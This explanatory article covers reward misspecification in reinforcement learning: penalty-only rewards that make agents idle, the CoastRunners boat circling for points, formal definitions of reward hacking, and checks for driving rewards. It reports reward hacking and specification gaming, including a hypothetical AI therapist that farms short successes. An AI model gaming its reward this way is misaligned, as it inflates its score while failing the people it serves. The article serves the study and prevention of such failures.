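# Reward functions that ignore real-world payoff: how agents reach useless solutions and how rewards are revised

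## What a reward function is, and how it can leave out the point of the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Everything the agent acts upon is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and the return is the total reward it collects over one run of the task. During training, the learning algorithm tries different ways of acting and shifts the policy towards those that bring a higher return. Because most tasks involve chance, the algorithm works with the expected return of a policy π, written J(π).

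*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, stand still and wait for someone to bring one, or, when its battery is low, return to the charger. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the robot has to balance the two to get a high return. The designer doesn't need to know the right balance beforehand. The chapter advises designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the method to the agent. For instance, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

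Suppose the designer removes the +1 and keeps the −3. A robot that waits forever then has a return of 0, which is the highest possible. A careful robot that searches only on a full battery and recharges whenever the charge drops also has a return of 0. The −3 is an avoidance term, which penalises an unwanted event. The +1 was the payoff term, which scores the useful result, and without it the reward does not distinguish a robot that does its job from one that does nothing. Similarly, a program rewarded only for going unnoticed can score highest with settings so slow that it achieves nothing.

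### The true objective and the proxy reward

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the proxy reward is the function the agent trains on. The two rarely match outside games with a clear winner. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to include arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and other factors, all measured reliably and weighted correctly.

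Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the designer's ranking of outcomes. If the designer prefers outcome A to outcome B, a proxy that scores B at least as high as A is misspecified. The can robot's reward fails this test without the +1. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its proxy reward while failing or harming the true objective.

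Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let R₁ be the proxy reward and R₂ the true reward. The pair is hackable if the set of policies contains some π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

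In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but raising the proxy reward never lowers the total value to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 to the owner. In a house of equal rooms, an omission is harmless in this sense if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that still counts. Omitting a payoff term is the opposite case, because the omitted part is usually worth more to the designer than everything that remains. With the can robot, if searching all the time is worth more than only waiting, even after counting rescues, the designer prefers the robot that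 searches, but the penalty-only reward favours the one that waits.

The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in trivial cases, where both rank the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. (They also cite a 2020 theorem that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a proxy that omits some of what matters can make the true return arbitrarily low.) A reward that never varies counts as unhackable even though an agent can learn nothing from it, so being unhackable in this formal sense doesn't mean a reward will produce anything useful.

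Laidlaw and colleagues object that a condition almost no real proxy can meet does not help a designer tell good proxies from bad. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises that proxy and ends up with a lower true return than the base policy had, so a mediocre result above that level does not count. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave as human drivers do, but the correlation breaks down once an agent trains on speed. For rewards without a payoff term, this test is more useful than the stricter condition, because an agent that does nothing will usually fall below what people achieved before.

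### CoastRunners, 2016

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, December 2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking in the video game CoastRunners. The game is a boat race, and most people take its goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

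The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, without needing to finish the course.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame the task specification, since the algorithm found a high return, as a good algorithm should. They treat the targets as badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping adds reward along the way to make a task easier to learn, but here the extra reward changed which policy was best. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that the reward function alone does not explain the result. The boat would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon,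 or if the targets had been placed a little differently. The problem persists in newer systems. Several of the 26 cases they collected come from models trained on internet-scale data, and they argue that greater capability can make the old failures worse.

The CoastRunners reward used targets along the route as a measure of progress, a reasonable proxy until the boat could hit targets without travelling the route. A reward made only of avoidance terms doesn't measure the result at all. This failure can be harder to notice. The boat was frantically busy, and its designers could see within seconds that something had gone wrong, whereas an agent with no payoff term may sit still and look merely cautious. The boat race needed a better measure of progress, while a reward of pure avoidance needs an added term for the result. Existing classifications can blur this distinction. *The Effects of Reward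 Misspecification* (2022), for example, sorts faulty proxies by whether they misweigh the designer's concerns, measure them by the wrong quantity or measure them over too narrow a domain.

### Why designers leave the payoff out

One reason a reward function can leave out the point of a task is that the payoff comes late. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reaches its destination, which is settled only at the end. On a trip of minutes or hours, a learning algorithm can hardly work out which of thousands of small actions deserve the credit. A collision closely follows the action that caused it, so it is much easier to score.

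In the extreme case, the payoff is so rare that the agent never reaches it. Dharna and colleagues describe NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this success, but agents reach it so seldom that a reward for it alone gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score instead. This leaves out the real payoff, and agents' behaviour reflected the omission in a 2021 competition, where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters without making progress towards the amulet.

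A reward function may also leave out the point of a task because measuring it is expensive or slow. Wang and colleagues note that true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, which is why developers of language models train on substitutes. Unwanted events, such as bumps or complaints, are often the easiest things about a task to measure, while finding out whether a passenger had a good journey or an answer helped the person who asked takes a person's time. OpenAI wrote in 2016 that designers frequently end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

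The last reason is harder to guard against because the designer never makes a decision. People who write a collision penalty for a delivery vehicle take it for granted that the vehicle will make deliveries. Krakovna and colleagues observe that many faulty assumptions in task design are details that "simply never occurred to the designer". *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) shows why testing may not reveal such a gap. It describes a designer, Alice, whose reward for a robot that crosses rough terrain assigns arbitrary values to lava because she never thought of lava. None of her test grounds contained any, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Alice left out a hazard, but testing can miss an omitted payoff in the same way. A collision penalty will look sound if the designer tries it only on cars that are already moving. The omission matters because, as Knox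 and colleagues stress, a reward function gives no weight to any outcome that it does not include.

### A wrong reward or a poor learner

An agent can be useless even when its reward function is right, because learning algorithms often settle on a policy well short of the best one available. Idleness is especially ambiguous, since either failed learning or a flawed reward can cause it. Knox and colleagues discuss a car that faces a heavy penalty for collisions. Early in training it drives so badly that it can expect to earn less from any trip than from staying still, and it may get stuck on the policy of not moving. The learning has failed in this case, because a competent driver would earn more under the same reward by making the trip. A car whose reward contains nothing for arriving will also stand still, but there the reward is at fault, because even skilled driving could not raise the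 car's return.

A designer can tell the cases apart by comparing the total reward, as written, for the agent's run and for a run the designer would have preferred, ideally one that differs only in the undesirable part. If the preferred run scores higher, the agent has failed to find a better solution that was available. If the agent's run scores higher, the reward encourages the wrong behaviour. A tie also counts against the reward, because it shows that the reward leaves out the difference the designer cares about. CoastRunners is a clear case of a faulty reward, because the circling boat outscored people who raced properly.

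In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) made the comparison exact by using a five-by-five grid, which is small enough to solve completely. The agent receives +10 for reaching the goal, eight steps from the start, and −0.1 for each step. Falling into either of two pits, each four steps from the start, ends the run and normally gives −10. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 percent. Jueng changed only the reward for falling into a pit and trained ten agents on each version.

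| Reward for a pit | Where the trained agents ended | Best possible return from the start | Policy that earns it | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | in a pit, 10 of 10 | 6.38 | walk to the goal | poor learning |
| +20 | in a pit, 10 of 10 | 16.86 | walk into a pit | wrong reward |

When the pit reward is +5, falling into a pit is worth about 4.0 from the start, compared with 6.38 for reaching the goal. The agents fell in because the pit was close and ended the run before they had discovered anything better. At +20, falling in was the best they could do under the reward, as it is whenever the pit reward is above about 7.77. The agents' behavior looked the same in both versions, and Jueng reports that he or she at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

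Few tasks can be solved exactly, as this one can, but a rough comparison needs only two runs and the reward function. Researchers often skip even that. Among eight papers on self-driving cars whose rewards included shaping terms, Knox and colleagues found that only three reported the return of the trained policies. The others gave different performance figures, so a reader can't tell how much a problem such as frequent collisions came from the reward and how much from imperfect training. If the preferred run has a higher return, the agent learned badly, but this shows only that the reward ranks those two runs correctly, and it may misrank others. Agents can also fail in unfamiliar situations even when the reward function is perfectly specified, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes.

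## Why a reward for avoidance alone favours doing little or nothing

In the can-robot example, a careful robot could match the return of an idle one by recharging before its battery ran flat. Most tasks do not allow this, because almost anything a machine does carries some chance of a bump, a complaint or a breakdown. If the reward consists only of penalties for such events, any extra activity lowers the expected return, so the agent scores best by doing as little as the task allows.

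### A hospital delivery cart

Take an invented example. A cart carries supplies around a hospital at a speed v, which its policy can set anywhere between 0.05 and 1.5 metres per second. In one shift it makes 40v deliveries, each worth 1 to the hospital, and has 4v² bumps, each costing 10. Bumps grow with the square of the speed because a faster cart covers more ground and also has less time to brake. The true value of a shift is therefore

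40v − 40v².

A reward that counts only bumps gives the cart −40v², which falls as speed increases, so the best choice is the lowest speed available. If the reward counts only deliveries, it is 40v, and the highest speed is best. The true value, 40v − 40v², peaks between these extremes at v = 0.5, where a little more speed gains as much from deliveries as it loses from bumps (40 = 80v).

| What the reward counts | Best speed under that reward (m/s) | Deliveries | Bumps | True value of the shift |
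|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps only | 0.05 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| Deliveries only | 1.5 | 60 | 9 | −30 |
| Both, at their true worth | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 10 |

At 0.05 m/s the cart needs more than half an hour to cover 100 metres. Two natural adjustments to the bump-only reward do not speed it up. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the score of every speed by the same factor, so the ranking of speeds doesn't change. Counting bumps per delivery instead of per shift brings deliveries into the formula, but 4v² bumps over 40v deliveries is v/10 bumps per delivery, which is still lowest at the lowest speed.

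Researchers who train agents expect this behaviour. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes the reward for a small two-legged robot that walks through a maze. The reward includes large bonuses for progress and a small one for forward motion, which is meant to discourage the robot from standing still to avoid collision penalties. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call the problem the "inaction trap", and their agents fell into it when trained on penalties alone.

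Whether an idle agent is useless or harmful depends on what would happen without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the baseline value as what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent, and calls anything below it detrimental. Catastrophe is further down, so a robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but not catastrophic. If the cart only adds to what the hospital's porters already carry, the baseline is 0, so the slow cart is nearly worthless and the fast one does damage. If the cart instead replaces a porter whose work was worth 8 a shift, the baseline is 8, and the slow cart is detrimental too, although it hardly ever bumps into anything.

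### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

The cart has only one thing to choose, its speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed that the same thing happens in a much more general setting. (This is the work behind the theorem on omissions that Skalse and colleagues cite.)

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something the designer wants more of. True utility, U(s), rises with every attribute of the state s. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. More of one attribute therefore leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The designer gives the agent a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The agent then changes the world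 bit by bit, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

The cart fits this model if its two attributes are the number of deliveries, d, and the negative of the number of bumps. The resource limit is that d deliveries result in at least d²/400 bumps. The lowest possible number of deliveries is two.

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it scores. If the agent's changes to the world settle down at some state s*, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is short:

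1. Suppose the proxy is as high as possible at s*, but some omitted attribute k is still above its minimum.
2. Lower k slightly. Since C rises with every attribute, C is now strictly below zero, which means there are resources to spare.
3. Use them to raise some scored attribute j. Since C is continuous, a small enough increase keeps C at or below zero, so the new state is possible.
4. The proxy ignores k, so lowering k cost it nothing, and raising j increased it. The new state therefore has a higher proxy score than s*, which contradicts step 1.

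For the bump-only cart, k is deliveries and j is avoiding bumps. As long as the cart makes more than two deliveries, it can drive a little more slowly, giving up a fraction of a delivery to bump into things slightly less often.

Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), points out that the proof relies only on the proxy and the resource limit and uses nothing about true utility. The omitted attributes therefore fall whether the designer values them a lot, a little or not at all. The theorem is very general for this reason, but for the same reason it does not by itself show that anything bad has happened. It also does not show how long the fall takes.

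Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the fall in true utility is ruinous. The first is that for every level u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can produce this, because each extra unit of an attribute then adds less utility for the resources it takes. The second condition is that an attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. Given compactness, for any level u, however low, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's minimum lies below it, maximising the proxy leaves true utility at u or less. Without compactness, some incomplete proxies can be maximised without this result.

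The second condition explains why the cart's two bad rewards fail differently. When the reward leaves out bumps, the damage depends on the motor's top speed. At 3 m/s, a shift would be worth −240. When the reward leaves out deliveries, the damage is limited because the cart cannot make fewer than zero deliveries. A reward with only avoidance terms usually omits a benefit of this kind, so it tends to produce a useless agent rather than a ruinous one. The exception is when a lot already depends on the task, as when an ambulance does great harm by staying in its garage to avoid every collision.

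### A recommender that gets better, then worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that picks content for users. True utility is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers score the system only on A and B.

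The paper imagines a system that starts out with high diversity and well-being, but it does not give the numbers. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses up the whole limit of 100, and that no attribute can fall below 0. If the agent raises A and B together and lets C and D shrink together, it passes through these states:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy score (A + B) | True utility |
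|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value possible, and then falls to 14.1, below where it started. Anyone who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement. The trade-off is especially poor in the last row, where the move from 14 to 14.1 raises the proxy by about 0.14 and lowers true utility by about 1.9. An agent that stopped one percent short of the maximum would have avoided most of that loss.

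The example also shows that the result depends heavily on what the reward omits and how low the attributes can fall. If the designers had scored three attributes instead of two, the agent would have ended with about 5.8 of each and a true utility of 17.3. This is below 20 but better than the starting point, even though the fourth attribute still drops to zero. True utility can't become arbitrarily low in this example because no attribute can go below zero.

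Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2 on this basis. First, the theorem shows only that proxy optimisation would be terrible if the minimums were low enough, and they may not be. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness and beauty, x and y, with true utility x + y and a limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with a true utility of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world started at (3, 3) but a small gain if it started at (2, 2). Second, compactness rules out every utility function with a floor, yet it seems reasonable to think that there is a limit to how bad things can get.

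Neth prefers a condition on the starting point, called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then guarantees a loss, without requiring compactness or very low minimums. A hospital whose cart now runs at 0.5 m/s meets this condition, because a shift is worth 10 today and no shift with the minimum of two deliveries can be worth more than 1.9. Training that cart only to avoid bumps must therefore make its shifts worth less than they are today.

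Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender doesn't meet the condition, because a state with no diversity can still be worth 17.3 if the other three attributes share the resources. Maximising A and B still lowers the recommender's value from 16 to 14.1, because it drives both omitted attributes to zero at once, which a condition on a single attribute can miss.

### Rewarding a step on the way

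A designer faced with an idle cart might reward a step towards delivery, such as reaching the door of the ward. This can fail even if the delivery itself has a much larger reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows why with a three-state example.

In the common state, where the agent spends most of its time, the true reward is 0 per step. The second state, the means, has a true reward of −1 because getting to the goal takes some effort. The third state, the end, has a large true reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, and then arrives at the means. There it can stay or move on to the end, after which it returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

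The paper's figure uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves on takes an average of 17 steps per round: 15 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It collects 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the means, where it gives a small positive reward x instead of −1. A full round now earns 20 + x over 17 steps, whereas staying at the means earns x at every step. Staying is better if

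x > (20 + x)/17, which works out as x > 1.25.

So a reward for the means just over one sixteenth of the reward for the end is enough to make the agent go to the means and never leave. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average any policy can have in this world.

The reward needed to trap the agent shrinks towards zero as the end becomes rarer, that is, as ε approaches zero. Marklund and colleagues discuss a proxy that gives M/20 for the means, which is 1 in this case. With ε = 1/15, that reward is slightly too small to trap the agent, because a full round still earns 21/17, or about 1.24, per step. Once ε drops below 1/19, the reward is large enough.

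Their general result is about proxies that mix up reward with value. The value of a state is how much reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, compared with the average. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end is one step away. Write r for the true reward, V for the value and r̂ for the proxy. The proxy conflates the two to degree β if, after rescaling and shifting, r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV, with β above 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the agent gets stuck at the means once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, their formulas give a tipping point of β at about 0.13.

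Reward shaping often introduces this kind of mix-up. It can also happen when a program learns the reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, because people tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, and the program assumes they are judging only the reward received so far, then with unlimited data it learns the value function and treats it as the reward. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that gets reward for each short success, and none after the patient has recovered, may do best by arranging one-minute successes for ever.

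The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect the problem wherever an agent can reach the end only rarely but can freely return to the means or remain there. For example, the cart can wait at the ward door easily and safely, but after completing a delivery it has to make a long trip back to the store before the next one.

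### When an omission does no harm

A reward can safely omit an attribute that does not compete with the ones it scores. Economists have studied this question for contracts between employers and workers. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises their work, which includes a 1991 paper by Holmström and Milgrom. In that summary, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Theorem 1 assumes that attributes compete, because raising any one uses up some of the same limited resources.

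One change to the cart example illustrates the other case. Suppose a bump does no damage but stops the cart until someone restarts it, so that the cart misses ten deliveries. At speeds up to 1 m/s, the number of completed deliveries is then 40v − 40v². A reward that counts only deliveries is therefore highest at 0.5 m/s, which is the best speed. It needs no separate penalty for bumps because their only harm is the missed deliveries, which already lower the count.

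A bump-only reward is harder to rescue in this way, because idleness would have to cause bumps. In some tasks, idleness does lead to the penalised event. A controller that is penalised only when a pole falls has to keep balancing it, because the pole falls by itself. Likewise, passing beds will hit a cart that stands in a busy corridor. But this kind of reward encourages only the activity needed to prevent the event, and the cart might find a quiet corner to park in.

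Leaving an attribute out of the reward can also be harmless when the attributes compete for resources, provided the scored one is always the better use of them. In Neth's example, the true utility is x + 2y, with the limit x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy scores only y. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the agent ends at x = 0 and y = 5, which is also the best state by the true measure. A reward for avoidance alone would be harmless in this way only if preventing the unwanted event mattered more than everything the agent was built to do, in which case it would be cheaper not to build the agent.

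Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider removing the competition by requiring the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy agrees with true utility as long as those values stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They admit this is difficult in practice, since the designer would have to protect a large set of attributes without knowing what they all are.

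The remaining case is weak optimisation. The recommender improved for a while before it got worse, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this more generally. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, and the agent gives up omitted ones only when this helps the included ones, then small enough improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. At the recommender's starting point, the sensitivity of A and B is 0.5 and that of C and D is about 0.07, so A and B were the right two attributes for the designers to include at that point. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and optimising the same proxy further only lowers true utility.

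This can make a reward for avoidance alone look successful. If the cart starts at 1.5 m/s and is penalised only for bumps, it slows down as it trains, and the true value of a shift rises from −30 to 0 at 1 m/s and then to 10 at 0.5 m/s. Someone who checked the cart at that stage would conclude that the reward works well. With more training, the cart slows further and the value drops to 1.9, which still looks good compared with the initial −30.

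*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has a related theorem called Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that is penalised for straying from a set of default policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true objective. However tight the limit on how much information a proxy may carry about the true objective, some proxy within that limit beats the defaults when optimised at the right strength. This requires only that some of the defaults can turn out better than others. Under the paper's other assumptions, a highly capable agent that optimises without restraint causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an impractically large amount of information.

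The theorem shows that there is a right amount of optimisation, but not how to find it. Neth proposes stopping as soon as true utility starts to fall, but concedes that people often can't tell when that happens, especially if the effects are delayed. For the cart, stopping at 0.5 m/s would require someone to count the deliveries and weigh them against the bumps. The reward lacks this information, and a designer who had it could add it to the reward.

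### Rewards that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

Including every attribute does not solve the problem if the weights are wrong. If the cart's reward counts deliveries correctly but sets the penalty for a bump at 100 instead of 10, the best speed under this reward is 0.05 m/s, the same as with no payoff term. If the penalty is set at 5, the best speed is 1 m/s, where the damage from bumps cancels out the whole value of the deliveries.

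Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They study proxies that rise with every attribute the designer cares about but may trade attributes off at the wrong rate. Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, if the set of possible states is bounded, a proxy of this kind can push true value down to a given level or below, however the agent optimises it, exactly when some state on the frontier has true value that low. To prove this, they construct, for any chosen point on the frontier, a proxy that has its maximum there.

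More deliveries always come with more bumps, so every speed of the cart is on the frontier. For each speed between 0.05 and 1.5 m/s, some reward that values deliveries and penalises bumps makes that speed the best choice. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Some proxies that value both lead it to give up satisfaction entirely and serve as many meals as it can.

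A reward that includes every attribute guarantees that the agent ends up on the frontier, so it won't serve fewer meals to less satisfied customers when it could improve on both. This protection depends on the shape of the frontier, and if every state on it is reasonably good, no proxy of this kind can do much harm. The harm also depends on the size of the error. A cart whose reward sets the penalty for a bump at 20, twice the true figure, drives at 0.25 m/s, and its shift is still worth 7.5 out of a possible 10.

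The paper also looks at proxies that match the designer's ratings in almost every state. In one example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four settings, which the designer rates 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains crash. If a proxy copies the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1, an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. In a world with a continuum of states, a test that checks whether the proxy is close to the true objective in most places always lets some catastrophic proxies through, however strict it is, because a spike at the worst state can be too narrow for the test to rule out.

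These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the proofs do not show how often training would produce one. They also note that the spiked proxy is not a very natural function. A companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, explains that a probability is hard to give because it would require an assumption about which proxies training tends to produce. The obvious assumption, that simpler functions are more likely, can make the chance of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small, depending on how simplicity is measured.

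## How to check a reward function before training

The faults in the hospital cart's rewards were easy to see because a formula gave the true value of every speed. Real tasks have no such formula, but people can usually say which of two runs they prefer, and a reviewer can work out on paper whether that run gets the higher reward.

Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight sanity checks. A reward fails outright if it includes unsafe shaping, ranks runs differently from people, sets the wrong risk tolerance or has a loophole that an agent can learn to exploit. Missing attributes, redundant attributes, design by trial and error and an incomplete description of the task are only warnings. Omissions are warnings because some do no harm. For example, the cart's reward can leave out bumps because they already reduce its deliveries.

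### Listing what people care about

The review starts with a list of outcomes, preferably written before anyone looks at the reward. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. The list and its weights depend on whose interests count, since a taxi company, a regulator and a cyclist have different priorities.

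Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give a procedure for identifying a designer's basic aims and choosing how to measure them. The designer lists every aim, asks why each one matters, and then asks the same of each answer. In a driving task, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve to save time, while "drive smoothly" serves the passengers' comfort. Each basic aim then needs a measure, such as the length of the trip in seconds or a passenger's rating. If nothing measures an aim, they suggest splitting it into more concrete parts. If an agent could game the measure, they suggest using several measures, chosen so that the agent could game them all at once only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

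Their own example ends with four basic aims: minimise time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort. It only illustrates the procedure and isn't a finished reward, but it leaves out reaching the destination. A car that never leaves the garage would meet the last three aims, and it would also meet the first if a trip that never starts counts as taking zero time. A useful check for any such list is whether a machine that is switched off would satisfy it.

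Next, the reviewer marks which outcomes the reward covers. A car rewarded for progress but not for the passengers' experience may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections gives −0.01 for every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. It covers arrival, time and collisions, but not the other five outcomes on the driving list. Somebody should decide whether those omissions are acceptable, as they may be for a short crossing in a simulator.

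### Scoring a few runs by hand

The marked list doesn't show how the outcomes weigh against each other. To find out, the reviewer invents a few complete runs and adds up the reward for each. Four are enough to begin with: an idle run, a slow one, a successful one and a failed one. For the cart, they could be these shifts:

| Shift | Deliveries | Bumps | True value | Return if only bumps count | Return if only deliveries count |
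|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (left in its bay) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow (0.05 m/s) | 2 | 0.01 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 2 |
| Successful (0.5 m/s) | 20 | 1 | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Failed (1.5 m/s) | 60 | 9 | −30 | −90 | 60 |

The hospital would rank the successful shift first, then the slow, idle and failed ones. The bump-only reward puts the idle shift first and the successful one third, so comparing those two exposes the flaw. A reviewer who compared only success with failure would have passed this reward, because it ranks that pair correctly.

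One test, which Knox and colleagues call comparing preference orderings, checks whether a reward function ranks runs the way people do. For any two runs A and B, people should prefer B to A exactly when B has the higher return. A single exception proves that the reward has a flaw, and the flaw is serious if people feel strongly about that pair. The test works because people often find it easy to say which of two runs is better, even though they find it hard to score runs consistently. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe it as the most powerful method Knox knows of for finding misalignment.

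### Published driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues applied the test to research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. For each reward, they estimated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Collisions cannot happen in one of the ten tasks. Of the other nine rewards, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

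One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and small amounts for other things. On a 1 km trip, the car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for the speed it gained. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and a tiny fraction of a point for the crash, for a total of 501. The parked car gets 0, and a completed trip gets 1,003. Apart from the points missed on the second half of the trip, crashing loses the car about as many points as it earns by driving two metres.

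Scoring a run in which the agent stays idle exposes the errors in both kinds of reward. The score is too low under these CARLA rewards and too high under the cart's reward, which is based only on avoidance.

The exact returns depend on assumptions about speed and distance, although Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The mistake got past expert reviewers repeatedly, but the ten papers are a small sample from 2017 to 2020, so they are poor evidence of how common it is today.

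### How much risk a reward accepts

Ranking a crash below staying parked is a low bar. A reward can clear it and still favour a car that crashes on every sixth trip. Knox and colleagues therefore add a gamble. Suppose a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes. At some value of p, the gamble has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

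This p is the reward's indifference point. If the car is any safer, the reward favours driving. To make the figure easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert it to kilometres per crash. The car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash and covers half the distance on the trip that ends in the crash, so it travels (p/(1 − p) + ½) trip lengths per crash.

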